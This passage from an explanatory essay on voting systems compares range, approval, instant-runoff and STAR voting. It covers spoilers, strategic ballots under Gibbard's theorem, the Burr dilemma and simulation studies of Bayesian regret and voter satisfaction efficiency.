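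*Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington, 2018) explains that independence also conflicts with majority rule. Suppose one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. If the rule elects A, then without B in the race majority rule would elect C, so B was a spoiler. The same argument works whichever candidate wins. Any rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates therefore has spoilers in some elections with three.

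Range voting with fixed scores avoids this because it doesn't always follow the majority. If the 55 voters still gave Y an 8 with only X and Y running, Y would win by 890 to 550, although most voters prefer X. Those 55 could elect X by using the whole scale. The assumption that scores stay fixed, which rules out spoilers, is therefore hardest to believe in a two-way race, where voters have an obvious reason to stretch their scores.

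Darlington thinks independence isn't worth having. In simulations, he tried to pick the better of two candidates using only voters' opinions of other candidates, which independence excludes, and compared the results with those of Balinski and Laraki's median rule. When the two methods disagreed, his picked the better candidate more than half the time in 21 of 24 comparisons, and 58% of the time on average. This suggests that opinions of other candidates can be useful, but Darlington tested them against medians, not the totals used in range voting.

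Rejecting Arrow's independence condition doesn't necessarily favour range voting. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin considers the condition too strict because it prevents a voting rule from taking strength of preference into account. He proposes a weaker condition and proves that it and several common requirements together lead to Borda's points system.

### Approval voting and similar candidates

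Under approval voting, a new candidate can change the winner by changing which of the other candidates voters approve. Suppose voters approve every candidate whose utility to them is above their average for all the candidates running. With only X and Y running, X wins by 55 approvals to 45. Then Z enters. X's 55 supporters have utilities of 10 for X, 8 for Y and 0 for Z, an average of 6, so they now approve both X and Y. Y's 45 supporters have utilities of 10 for Y, 5 for X and 0 for Z, an average of 5, so they still approve only Y. Y wins with 100 approvals to 55 for X and 0 for Z.

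If voters instead approve every candidate they would find acceptable in office, their approvals of the other candidates don't change when someone enters or leaves the race. The proof for fixed scores then also applies to approval voting.

Identical candidates cause much less trouble. If Left had a twin whom every voter scored the same, both would get 697 points and one of them would beat Right, who has 610. Stretching the scores would not change this, because the twin would be no better than a voter's best existing candidate and no worse than the worst. In a plurality election, the twins would split Left's 48 votes.

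Theorists call this property independence of clones. It requires that if one of two clones wins, removing the other doesn't change the result. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) uses it to work out how instant-runoff voting should count tied ranks.

Approval voting can fail this test if voters approve every candidate whose utility to them is above the average. A voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 approves the first two candidates. If a twin of the favourite enters, the average rises from 5.3 to 6.5, and the voter stops approving the second candidate.

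Similar candidates rarely get exactly the same scores. Suppose half of Left's 48 supporters slightly prefer a newcomer with nearly the same views, and lower their scores for Left from 10 to 9. Left loses only 24 points and still beats Right by 673 to 610. Most of range voting's practical advantage over plurality voting comes from cases like this, but that advantage depends on each similar candidate's supporters being willing to give the other a high score.

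### Do people's ratings change with the field?

The most direct evidence comes from an online survey conducted just before the 2016 US presidential election. Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Voting Methods*, randomly divided about 2,350 people into two groups. One group saw four candidates, and the other saw the same four plus five more, including Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz. On a scale from 0 to 5, Hillary Clinton averaged 2.33 with four candidates and 2.32 with nine. Donald Trump averaged 1.89 and 2.00. The other two candidates on both lists each averaged 0.09 lower with nine candidates. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

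Approvals changed much more. Clinton's fell from 50.1% to 39.8% and Trump's from 42.0% to 33.7%, drops far larger than the sampling error. The survey therefore supports the assumption of fixed scores much better for range voting than for approval voting. But Clinton stayed ahead, because she and Trump each lost about a fifth of their approvals.

Individual changes could cancel out in the average scores. Some people may have marked Clinton down because they preferred Sanders, while others may have marked her up because they disliked Cruz. The respondents had also been hearing about most of these politicians for many months, so they could have had Sanders and Cruz in mind whichever list they saw. A candidate voters had never considered might have a larger effect.

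Other experiments did find that ratings depend on the alternatives. Loepp (2020), in *Who Else Is Running?*, asked people to evaluate candidates either alone or alongside a challenger. In some circumstances, both Republicans and Democrats changed their evaluations when there was a challenger, though in different ways. But going from one candidate to two is a bigger change than adding a fifth candidate to four, because a person who sees only one candidate has nobody to compare that candidate with.

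Wedell and Pettibone (1999), in *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice*, asked people to rate drawings of faces and varied the range of eye gaps and nose widths they saw. The participants' idea of the most pleasant face moved towards the average of the faces shown, sometimes enough to reverse which of two faces they preferred. Stretching scores can't cause such a reversal, because it never changes a voter's order of preference. If voters' ideals shifted in the same way, an extreme newcomer could make a fairly extreme candidate seem more moderate, and even a ranked ballot would record the change. The effect may be weaker in elections, though, because people have much firmer opinions about politicians than about line drawings.

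### How instant-runoff voting compares

Instant-runoff voting stops weak candidates from being spoilers without any assumption about scores. Green has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, its three ballots move to Left, and Left beats Right by 51 to 49. As long as voters' rankings of the others stay the same, the first candidate to drop out cannot be a spoiler, because the rest of the count proceeds as if that candidate had not run. Z has no first-place votes and would drop out too, so X would win by 55 to 45 with or without Z.

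Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate strong enough to survive the early rounds can still be a spoiler. In Burlington in 2009, Kurt Wright lost to Bob Kiss in the final round, but Andy Montroll would have won if Wright had not run. Darlington reports that voters found the result bizarre and soon abandoned the system. The problem may also grow with the number of candidates. In Green-Armytage's simulations with many candidates, losers had a reason to withdraw about as often under instant-runoff voting as under plurality voting.

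If Burlington had used range voting, and voters' scores for each candidate had not depended on who else was running, no losing candidate could have been a spoiler. The ballots recorded only rankings, so we cannot tell from them who would have won under range voting.

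## How would a strategic voter fill in a range ballot?

Voters who stretch their scores to fill the scale are still reporting their views honestly. A voter who cares only about the result may go further and give a decent second choice a 0 if that candidate threatens the voter's favourite, or a 10 if the favourite has no chance.

### Why scores don't remove the incentive

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no ordinary voting rule can make such calculations pointless. His theorem covers any procedure in which people's actions determine the outcome without any element of chance. An action is dominant for a person if it serves them at least as well as any alternative, whatever everyone else does. Gibbard proved that if there are at least three possible outcomes and everyone has a dominant action whatever their preferences, one person is a dictator who can bring about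 any outcome alone.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover range voting, because voters give scores, but Gibbard's theorem does, because it applies whatever voters may write on their ballots. Suppose a voter prefers Green to Left and Left to Right. If everyone else's ballots add up to 600 points for Left and 609 for Right, with Green far behind, the voter can elect Left only by giving Left a 10 and Right a 0. If the other ballots instead add up to 600 for Green and 609 for Left, with Right far behind, the voter can elect Green only by giving Green a 10 and Left a 0. No single ballot can give Left both a 10 and a 0, so the voter's best ballot depends on how other people vote.

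*Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) outlines the general proof, which uses Arrow's theorem. If everyone had a dominant ballot for every possible ranking of the candidates, a computer could take people's rankings and cast those ballots for them. It could also build a collective ranking by putting A above B whenever A would win if every voter moved A and B to the top of their list. Gibbard showed that this collective ranking would meet all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on a dictator, so there would have to be a dictator.

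Rules that use chance can avoid the problem. If officials drew one ballot at random and elected that voter's favourite, nobody could gain by lying. But Green, with 3% support, would win 3% of the time. The Center for Election Science's *Tactical Voting Basics* uses this example to argue that a rule's resistance to strategy is a poor measure of how good its winners are. Gibbard's theorem also doesn't show how often voters gain from strategy, or how much.

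### Why the best score is almost always 0 or 10

The formula for the value of a plurality vote also gives the value of one extra point for candidate i on a range ballot. With p(i, j) again standing for the chance of making or breaking a tie with j for first place, the point is worth

g(i) = sum over rivals j of p(i, j) × (u(i) − u(j)).

In a large electorate, a gap of two points between the leaders is about as likely as a gap of three or seven. The tenth point a voter gives to i is therefore worth as much as the first. If the voter gives each candidate i a score of s(i), the whole ballot is worth

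sum over candidates i of s(i) × g(i).

The voter chooses the scores but cannot change the values of g. If g(i) is positive, every extra point for i helps, so the best score is 10. If g(i) is negative, every extra point hurts, so the best score is 0. If g(i) is exactly zero, all scores are equally good, and only then is there no loss in choosing one between 0 and 10.

The Green supporter with utilities of 10 for Green, 7 for Left and 0 for Right can reuse the values from the plurality calculation, which were 0.000013 for Green, 0.006997 for Left and −0.007010 for Right. Plurality voting forces this voter to abandon Green for Left, which has the largest value, but on a range ballot the voter can give 10 to both Green and Left, because both values are positive, and 0 to Right.

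By the same numbers, the sincere range ballot, with a 7 for Left, is worth 0.0491 to this voter, or 70% of the strategic ballot's 0.0701. The sincere plurality vote is worth only 0.2% as much as the strategic plurality vote.

A voter with no information about the race can treat all ties as equally likely. With m candidates, g(i) then equals p × m × (u(i) − the average utility of all the candidates). Smith concludes that such a voter should give the top score to every candidate better than average and the bottom score to the rest. Weber's sincere approval ballot is therefore also this voter's best strategic ballot.

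For voters who have seen a poll, Smith proposes giving the better frontrunner the top score and the worse one the bottom score. The voter then goes through the other candidates from strongest to weakest, giving each the top score if they are worth more than the average of those already scored and the bottom score if they are worth less. This can put a worse candidate above a better one. Suppose the frontrunners are worth 10 and 8 to a voter, the third candidate 0 and the fourth 7. On a ballot scored from 0 to 10, the frontrunner worth 8 gets a 0, because the other is better, and the fourth candidate gets a 10, because 7 is above the average of 10, 8 and 0.

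For voting rules that add up ballots, Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, give a general condition under which strategic voters make no use of a finer scale. They call a ballot extremal if it differs from abstaining and is not a mixture of other available ballots. A ballot of 10, 7 and 0 is not extremal, because it is seven parts of 10, 10, 0 mixed with three parts of 10, 0, 0. The extremal range ballots have at least one 10, at least one 0 and nothing in between. Apart from the size of the numbers, these are also the extremal approval ballots. Núñez and Laslier prove that two rules with the same extremal ballots are strategically equivalent in large elections, so range voting among strategic voters becomes approval voting. The case for the finer scale then depends on people who don't vote strategically.

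The result doesn't hold in small electorates, where a voter may know that particular gaps are likely. Suppose a committee of four chooses between Green, Left and Right, and one member prefers them in that order. The other three members' scores for Green, Left and Right add up either to 12, 16 and 5 or to 3, 14 and 18. The member gives Green a 10 and Right a 0. Giving Left a 5 elects Green 22 to 21 in the first case and Left 19 to 18 in the second. Any other score for Left does worse in one of the two cases. Even so, *Overstating*, an earlier paper on the same question, reports that adding grades does little to change who can win a small election.

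### The leader rule

The formula requires a voter to estimate the chance of every possible tie. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, found a shortcut for approval voting that requires only a guess at who will come first and second:

- Any candidate whom the voter likes better than the expected winner gets an approval.
- The expected winner gets one only if the voter likes the expected runner-up less.
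- The remaining candidates get none.

He later named this strategy the leader rule in *The Leader Rule* (2009). According to the eigenletter, a newsletter, Rob LeGrand had found the same strategy independently in 2002. A voter can follow it on a range ballot by giving a 10 to each candidate they would approve under the rule and a 0 to the others.

Laslier assumes that each approval has a small chance of going unrecorded, independently of the others. As the electorate grows, a trailing candidate's chance of tying for first place with anyone but the leader becomes negligible compared with the chance of tying with the leader, because the leader would have to fall behind them both. A voter should therefore compare each trailing candidate with the leader, and the leader with the runner-up. Smith instead treats a trailing candidate's ties with all the stronger candidates as equally likely, which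 is why his rule can put a worse candidate above a better one. The leader rule never does this, and in the example with four candidates it would give points only to the frontrunner worth 10.

The table applies the rule to the 100 voters in the example with Right, Left and Green, under four different expectations.

| Expected winner | Expected runner-up | Right | Left | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
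| Right | Green | 730 | 510 | 270 |
| Right | Left | 490 | 510 | 270 |
| Left | Green | 490 | 970 | 30 |
| Left | Right | 490 | 510 | 30 |

The result matches what the voters expected only in the last row. Right's 49 supporters and Left's 48 give points only to their own candidate. Green's three supporters give a 10 to both Green and Left, so Left beats Right by 510 to 490 and Green still gets 30 points.

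In the first row, everyone expects a contest between Right and Green. Left got no votes under plurality voting when voters expected this, and the result confirmed their expectation. Under range voting, people who prefer Left to Right can support Left without weakening their vote between Right and Green, so Left gets 510 points and comes second. If voters then expect Right to come first and Left second, Left wins. Correcting their expectations again leads to the last row.

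Laslier proves that this happens more generally. Under the leader rule, each voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates, so the two approval shares add up to 100%. If the result is as expected, the leader has more than half and would beat the runner-up head-to-head. Every other candidate is approved only by voters who prefer that candidate to the leader, and gets fewer approvals than the runner-up, so would also lose to the leader head-to-head. The winner is therefore the Condorcet winner. If there is a Condorcet winner with a single strongest challenger, Laslier finds that a large election has only one equilibrium, in which the Condorcet winner is elected. If there is no Condorcet winner, a majority will always prefer somebody else to the expected winner, and expectations never settle on a clear leader and runner-up.

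This depends on what voters are uncertain about. *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting* gives an example in which nobody knows how many people will vote, and a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first loses in equilibrium. When a person stays home, every candidate they would have approved loses a vote, so candidates' totals rise and fall together. Laslier's model rules out this link between totals. *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, by Durand, Macé and Núñez, studies three-candidate elections with the same uncertainty about turnout. In some of the stable equilibria, a voter's best ballot depends only on how they rank the candidates, as in Laslier's model, but in others it also depends on how strong their preferences are.

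### Is it always safe to support a favourite?

Giving a favourite the top score can never hurt a range voter, as long as everyone else's ballots stay the same. Raising the favourite's score to 10 without changing the voter's other scores increases the favourite's total and leaves every other total the same. The winner is then either the same candidate as before or the favourite, whom the voter prefers to all the others. By the same reasoning, giving a 0 to the candidate the voter likes least can never hurt.

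A plurality voter has no such guarantee, because a vote for Green is a vote withheld from Left and may let Right win.

Instant-runoff voting doesn't offer this safety either. In Burlington in 2009, the supporters of Kurt Wright who preferred Andy Montroll to the winner, Bob Kiss, could have done better as a group by ranking Montroll first.

With three candidates, a range voter's only difficult decision is therefore what to do with the middle one.

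### When a second choice defeats the first

A voter's score for a middle candidate can help that candidate beat the voter's favourite. In the sincere count, Left beat Right by 697 to 610, and Right's own 49 supporters had given Left 196 of its points. If all 49 had given Left a 0, Right would have won by 610 to 501. Right would still have won if only 22 of them had done so.

Range voting lacks the protection that reformers call "later-no-harm", which ensures that supporting further candidates can never hurt a voter's favourite. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* treats its absence as a fatal flaw in both approval and range voting. FairVote argues that people who vote for only their favourite will gain an advantage over those who follow the ballot instructions and support several candidates. It considers both methods suitable only for low-stakes elections,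 because it believes voters who understand the rule will always do better than those who don't.

Plurality voting satisfies later-no-harm because voters cannot support a second candidate. Instant-runoff voting satisfies it because officials look at a voter's second choice only after the first has been eliminated. As a result, they may eliminate a candidate such as Montroll before counting much of that candidate's support. Range voting lets voters support a favourite safely, while instant-runoff voting lets them add a second choice safely. According to *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023), nobody has yet proposed a non-random voting rule that does both when there are more than two candidates.

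As FairVote says, Right's supporters had a reason to bullet vote, but bullet voting would have been a mistake for Green's supporters. In the last row of the table, Left won only because Green's three supporters also gave Left a 10. If they had given points to Green alone, Right would have won by 490 to 480.

The dispute is partly about whether range voting would turn into plurality voting. *The "bullet voting" bugaboo*, a page on RangeVoting.org, quotes Hendrik Hertzberg, then a FairVote board member, who wrote in 2010 that approval voting often leads to bullet voting and that range voting encourages it too. If all 100 voters in the example are fully strategic, the 97 whose favourite is a frontrunner do bullet vote, so most ballots look like plurality ballots. But the other three, who would have been spoilers under plurality voting, can support Green and still help Left to win.

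### The Burr dilemma

Bullet voting is more dangerous when two allied candidates are both strong. Suppose 45 voters support only C and have no preference between A and B. Another 30 prefer A to B, 25 prefer B to A, and all 55 like C least. The table shows the approvals, assuming each allied camp acts as a group. On a range ballot, every number would be ten times as large.

| | B's camp approves both | B's camp approves only B |
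|---|---|---|
| **A's camp approves both** | A 55, B 55, C 45: A and B tie | A 30, B 55, C 45: B wins |
| **A's camp approves only A** | A 55, B 25, C 45: A wins | A 30, B 25, C 45: C wins |

If both camps cooperate, A and B tie. Each camp can then elect its own candidate by no longer approving the other camp's candidate. If both do so, their choices split the vote, as happens under plurality voting, and C wins with 45 approvals, although 55 voters like C least.

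*The Burr dilemma in approval voting* (Nagel, 2007) names the problem after Aaron Burr, who tied with his ally Thomas Jefferson in the US presidential election of 1800, when each elector had two equal votes. Nagel compares their position to a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A candidate who encourages some supporters to bullet vote may provoke the ally to do the same, until both sides are voting as they would under plurality voting.

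The risk of C winning depends on how much the camps like each other's candidates. Suppose each camp values its own candidate at 10, the ally at 8 and C at 0. If the other camp approves both candidates with probability q, approving both is worth 9q + 8(1 − q), counting a tie between the allies as 9. Bullet voting is worth 10q. The two are equal when q is 8/9, so in one equilibrium each camp bullet votes one time in nine, and C wins one time in 81. If each camp values the ally at only 4, each bullet votes with probability 3/7, and C wins about 18% of the time.

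The leader rule can help, but it doesn't determine which ally's camp should approve both allies. If everyone expects A to win and C to come second, B's camp approves both allies, A's camp approves only A, and A wins with 55. If everyone expects B to win and C to come second, the reverse happens and B wins. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. Laslier's proof of a single equilibrium doesn't apply, because it requires every voter to have a preference between any two candidates, and C's supporters don't care whether A or B wins. If all of them preferred A to B, only the first equilibrium would remain.

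Warren Smith and Tom Smith, who are not related, concede that Nagel has a valid point and that vote splitting can occur under approval voting, "contrary to advertising". They object to Nagel's name for the problem, since in 1800 the two allies took the top two places and the spiral of retaliation never happened. But the tie was half of Nagel's problem, because neither ally can be sure of winning if they cooperate fully.

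They answer that range voters can express a slight preference. On a scale up to 99, a voter might give one ally 99 and the other 97. On a scale from 0 to 10, if the A and B camps each give the other's candidate a 9, A wins with 525 points to B's 520 and C's 450. The camps can be somewhat selfish without changing the winner, since even if both gave the ally only a 7, A would win with 475 points to B's 460.

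Each camp still has an incentive to go lower, though. If B's camp cuts its score for A from 9 to 8, B wins by 520 to 500. If A's camp then does the same to B, A wins by 500 to 490. By the time both camps have cut their scores to 5, A has 425 points and B has 400, so C wins. A finer scale makes it easier to cooperate while still showing a preference, but it doesn't give purely strategic voters a reason to stop at 9.

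### Do honest voters lose out?

In a contest between Right and Left, only the gap between a range ballot's two scores affects the result. Someone who gives them 10 and 0 has 10 points of influence. In the example, Right's sincere supporters have 6, because they give Left a 4. Half of Left's supporters have 5 and the other half have 10. Critics consider this unfair because people who give moderate scores, as the ballot is designed to let them, have less influence than people who exaggerate.

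In an extreme case from Darlington, 98 voters score A one point above B on a scale from 0 to 100, and one voter gives A a 0 and B a 100. B wins by two points, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A. The single voter might feel that strongly, but a strategic supporter of B would fill in the same ballot.

That result is also fragile, since A would win if just one of the 98 gave A a 100 and B a 0. A more realistic danger is that one side exaggerates much more than the other. The table shows what happens in the example as more groups vote strategically.

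| Who votes strategically | Right | Left | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 610 | 697 | Left |
| Right's supporters | 610 | 501 | Right |
| Right's and Left's supporters | 490 | 501 | Left |
| Everyone | 490 | 510 | Left |

Left wins if all voters are sincere or all are strategic, but Right wins if only its own supporters are strategic. A party can therefore win an election it would otherwise lose if its voters are better informed or its leaders tell them to give every other candidate a 0. Simulations can test how often such mixtures of sincere and strategic voters elect a poor winner.

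One reply, from the Center for Election Science, is that a majority can always protect itself by bullet voting for a shared favourite, because the other voters are too few to give any rival as many points. This is true, but the majority has to know that it needs to act. Right's opponents in the table are also a majority, and they lose if they keep voting sincerely while Right's supporters vote strategically.

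Plurality voting also puts honest voters at a disadvantage, but different ones. An honest plurality voter has full influence over the contest between the frontrunners if their favourite is one of them, and none otherwise. In the example, Green's three supporters lose all of that influence by voting honestly, while the other 97 voters keep all of theirs. Under range voting, Green's supporters keep 7 of their 10 points of influence when they vote honestly, but Right's supporters and half of Left's lose about half of theirs. Range voting therefore reduces the penalty for supporting a minor candidate, but gives many more people a reason to exaggerate.

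Another possible remedy is to compare medians instead of totals, as Balinski and Laraki's rule does. Darlington explains that under this rule, a voter who already scores B above B's median and A below A's median cannot help B by exaggerating. Under range voting, exaggerating adds to B's lead unless the voter already gives B the maximum and A the minimum.

### What STAR's runoff changes

The runoff in STAR voting counts only which finalist each voter scored higher, so a voter who gives the finalists 5 and 4 has the same influence on it as one who gives them 5 and 0. A voter who gives both a 5 has no influence on the runoff. Wolk and colleagues argue that this gives people a reason to use the middle of the scale. In Darlington's case, A and B would both be finalists, and A would win the runoff by 98 to 1.

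The runoff also stops the simplest strategy in the example from working. If the voters halve their sincere scores to fit STAR's scale and round halves up, Left has 350 points, Right 317 and Green 87. Left then beats Right 51 to 49 in the runoff. If Right's supporters cut their score for Left from 2 to 0, Left's total would fall to 252, but Left would still reach the runoff and win it.

Right's supporters would have to keep Left out of the runoff by giving Left a 0 and Green, their last choice, a 4. Green would then have 283 points to Left's 252, and Right would beat Green in the runoff by 73 to 27. If the rest voted sincerely, this strategy would need 44 of Right's 49 supporters, compared with 22 for the simple strategy under range voting. Left's supporters could also defeat it by giving Green a 0.

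With the runoff, supporters of a minor candidate can no longer always safely give their favourite a top score. That score might put the favourite into the runoff in place of a compromise candidate, and the favourite might then lose to someone the compromise candidate would have beaten. A score for a second choice can also still help it defeat the voter's first choice. The campaign group STAR Voting accepts that its method allows both problems, but says they are rare and that voters should still give their favourite five stars. Wolk and colleagues argue that researchers should compare rules by how often such failures occur and how much harm they do, not only by whether they are possible.

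## Which rule elects better winners in simulations?

To find out how often a voting rule elects a poor winner, researchers need to know how much each voter values each candidate. Real ballots don't record this, so researchers simulate thousands or millions of elections with invented voters.

### How a simulation works

*Bayesian Regret for Dummies*, a page on the campaign site RangeVoting.org, describes the usual procedure:

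1. Use random numbers to give each voter a utility for each candidate.
2. Turn the utilities into ballots. Sincere voters look only at their own utilities, while strategic voters also look at a simulated poll.
3. Count the ballots and find the winner.
4. Add up all the voters' utilities for the winner, and subtract this from the highest total that any candidate has.

A rule's Bayesian regret is the average difference, over many simulated elections, between the highest total utility of any candidate and the total utility of the winner. A rule that always elected the candidate with the highest total utility would have a regret of zero.

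The example with Right, Left and Green is one such election if the scores in the table are the voters' true utilities. Left has the highest total, 697. Range voting elects Left, so the regret for range voting is zero. Plurality voting elects Right, whose total is 610, so the regret for plurality voting is 87.

Regret grows with the number of voters and the scale of the utilities, which makes it hard to compare between studies. Voter satisfaction efficiency solves this by setting the best possible result at 100% and a random winner at 0%. The Center for Election Science gives the formula:

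efficiency = 1 − (regret of the rule) / (regret of a random winner).

Choosing the winner at random in the example would give an average total of about 486, and so an average regret of about 211. Plurality's efficiency in this one election is therefore 1 − 87/211, or 59%. Simulations average the regrets over all their elections before dividing.

Smith found the idea in a 1983 study by Robert Bordley, who credited it partly to the economist John Harsanyi. Weber had published similar figures in 1977. *Election Simulator 3000*, a program library that reproduces some of these early results, puts plurality's efficiency at 81% with two candidates, 75% with three and 70% with four. The efficiency of Borda's points system rises from 81% to 89% as the number of candidates grows.

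Samuel Merrill ran further comparisons in the 1980s. Smith complained that Bordley and Merrill simulated only sincere voters and that no earlier study included range voting. He also suspected a bug in Merrill's program, because it rated majority rule as perfect with two candidates. But that rating would be correct if Merrill had scaled every voter's utilities to the same range, since all preferences between two candidates would then be equally strong.

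### Smith's comparison

Smith's study of 2000 covered 31 systems, counting sincere and strategic voting under the same rule separately. He tried 144 combinations of settings, with 5 to 200 voters, two to five candidates and six ways of generating utilities. The simplest way gives each voter an independent random utility between 0 and 1 for each candidate. Others give voters and candidates positions on up to four political issues, and a voter gets a higher utility from candidates on the same side. Smith ran between about 670,000 and 20 million elections for each combination.

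The table shows his results for five-candidate elections. The first two columns of figures come from elections with 20 voters and random utilities, and the last comes from elections with 50 voters and two issues.

| Rule and type of voter | Regret | Efficiency | Efficiency with two issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, sincere | 0.049 | 97% | 95% |
| Approval, sincere | 0.206 | 86% | 84% |
| A Condorcet method, sincere | 0.222 | 85% | 85% |
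| Instant-runoff, sincere | 0.323 | 78% | 76% |
| Plurality, sincere | 0.486 | 68% | 62% |
| Range, strategic | 0.316 | 79% | 77% |
| Instant-runoff, strategic | 0.915 | 39% | 39% |
| Plurality, strategic | 0.915 | 39% | 39% |
| Random winner | 1.502 | 0% | 0% |

(A Condorcet method is a rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.)

Range voting had the lowest regret in all 144 settings, whether the voters were sincere or strategic. The result for sincere voters is close to automatic, because the measure adds up utilities and range voting adds up scores. The two sums differ only because Smith's sincere voters normalise their ratings, which hides how much each voter cares about the election as a whole.

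This loss of information matters less as the number of candidates grows. The next table shows the efficiency of the two rules with random utilities and 20 voters.

| | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, sincere | 81% | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| Plurality, sincere | 81% | 76% | 72% | 68% |
| Range, strategic | 81% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Plurality, strategic | 81% | 54% | 44% | 39% |

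With two candidates, both rules amount to a majority vote. With more candidates, each voter is more likely to have one whose utility is close to 1 and another whose utility is close to 0, so normalised ratings come closer to the true utilities. A plurality ballot leaves out more of what the voter thinks as the number of candidates grows.

The percentages can exaggerate how much the choice of rule matters. Sincere plurality's regret of 0.486 is the total for 20 voters, or about 0.024 per voter on a scale from 0 to 1. Random utilities make all the candidates almost equally good for the electorate as a whole, so even choosing the winner at random produces a regret of only about 0.075 per voter.

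### How Smith chose the frontrunners

The 39% figure for strategic plurality voting depends on Smith's odd assumption that strategic voters always treat candidates 1 and 2 as the frontrunners. He reasoned that because the utilities are random, a poll was equally likely to rank the candidates in any order. But this means a candidate's standing in the poll does not depend on how many voters like that candidate.

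Under plurality voting, all the strategic voters then vote for whichever of candidates 1 and 2 they prefer, so the election becomes a majority vote between two candidates picked at random. Smith also tested that procedure as one of his 31 systems, and its regret was 0.91523, compared with 0.91522 for strategic plurality.

The figure also follows from the two-candidate elections, where a random winner had a regret of 0.729 and a majority vote reduced it by 0.587, to 0.142. With five candidates, a random winner has a regret of 1.502, and subtracting 0.587 gives 0.915. The three extra candidates tend to make the best available candidate better, but none of them can win. Smith notes in *Range Voting and Best Voting Systems*, a lecture outline, that strategic plurality would end up little better than a random choice if the field kept growing.

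Strategic range voters start from the same arbitrary frontrunners, giving one the top score and the other the bottom score. But they also score the other three candidates, so a popular one can still win. The comparison is therefore good evidence that range voting works better than plurality voting when the poll is badly wrong. Ordinary polls usually put popular candidates in front, so the comparison is poor evidence of how plurality voting performs with them.

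The arbitrary poll also makes range voting less efficient. Its efficiency is 79% when voters use the poll, compared with 86% when they ignore it and approve every candidate they rate above their own average.

### Why strategic instant-runoff voting got the same result

When voters are strategic, instant-runoff voting has the same regret as plurality because Smith's voters rank the frontrunner they prefer first and the other last. The two frontrunners receive all the first places, every other candidate drops out, and the majority's choice wins. Smith proved that four other rules give the same result when voters behave this way, and he called the theorem "very damning testimony" against the rules he tested as improvements on plurality.

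The result depends on the ballots Smith assumed. Under instant-runoff voting, a Green supporter gains nothing by ranking Left first if Green is sure to drop out first, because the ballot will move to Left anyway. *Bayesian Regret for Dummies* concedes that nobody knows the best strategy for instant-runoff voting and that the one in the simulation is not the best. Smith expected better strategies to harm society more, but they could also involve less exaggeration.

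If voters are strategic on range ballots but sincere on ranked ones, range voting's advantage over the ranked rules mostly disappears. Sincere instant-runoff voting has a regret of 0.323, close to strategic range voting's 0.316, and the Condorcet method has a lower regret, 0.222. Smith lists this as a possible way around his conclusion, but he thinks voters would have to be "deluded" to rank sincerely.

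Range voting has lower regret than plurality voting even when range voters are strategic and plurality voters are sincere. With random utilities, the regret is 0.316 for range voting and 0.486 for plurality voting. With two issues, it is 0.231 and 0.379.

*Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, from RangeVoting.org, makes a much larger claim, that the rule "effectively doubles the benefit brought about by the invention of democracy". This holds only if voters are strategic and believe an arbitrary poll. In that case, plurality improves on a random winner by 0.587, and range voting improves on plurality by a further 0.600. With sincere voters, plurality improves on a random winner by 1.016, and range voting adds only 0.437.

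### Poorly informed voters and mixed electorates

After reading a draft, the political scientist Steven Brams told Smith that range voting might not work well with poorly informed voters. Smith responded by adding a random error to each voter's opinion of each candidate. In the most severe version, the typical error was as large as the scale itself, which ran from 0 to 1.

With 200 voters, five candidates and errors of this size, efficiency was 26% for sincere range voting and 19% for sincere plurality. With strategic voters, it was 22% for range voting and 11% for plurality. Range voting still had the lowest regret, but the quality of voters' information now mattered far more than the choice of rule.

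Real electorates also contain both sincere and strategic voters. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (Ogren, 2023) cites an estimate that about 35% of British voters are strategic. In the example with Right, Left and Green, range voting went wrong with a mixture of the two, because Right won when only its own supporters exaggerated.

Smith later tested this in simulations. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters* reports that range voting still had a lower regret than instant-runoff and Condorcet methods, even in conditions meant to make the problem severe. If strategic voters ranked candidates as they did in his first study, the comparison again put the ranked rules at a disadvantage. A low average regret also doesn't rule out a party winning some elections by exaggerating more than its opponents.

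A few sincere voters can also improve the result. Smith adapts an example from the mathematician Donald Saari, in which 999 voters like A best, B slightly less and C not at all, while one voter likes C best and A least. If everyone approves their top two, B beats A by 1,000 approvals to 999. If they instead score the candidates from 0 to 10, and 20 of the 999 sincerely give B a 9 while everyone else uses only 0 and 10, A wins by 9,990 points to 9,980. Smith guessed that about 10% of voters would be sincere.

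### Voters in clusters

In 2017 the statistician Jameson Quinn tried to build more realistic electorates. The Center for Election Science, which published the work, says that random utilities produce too many near-ties, because no candidate is really better than the others. It also faults the common alternative, which places voters and candidates in a single bell-shaped distribution of opinion, because majority cycles almost never happen there.

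In Quinn's simulations, voters belong to clusters instead. A voter might be in a liberal cluster on social issues and an isolationist one on foreign policy, and clusters differ in how much they care about each set of issues. Voters are less satisfied with candidates whose views are further from their own. Quinn tried electorates that were all sincere, all strategic or mixed, including a case in which only the runner-up's supporters voted strategically.

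Quinn also sorted the elections by what makes them difficult:

| Type of election | Share of elections |
|---|---|
| Easy: the Condorcet winner also has the most first choices | almost 50% |
| Spoiler: the Condorcet winner has fewer first choices than someone else, but would win a runoff among the top three | 9% |
| Centre squeeze: the Condorcet winner would come third in that runoff | 9% |
| Chicken dilemma: the winner of that runoff is the weakest of the three in head-to-head contests | 7% |
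| Condorcet cycle: no candidate beats all the others | 2% |
| Other | 25% |

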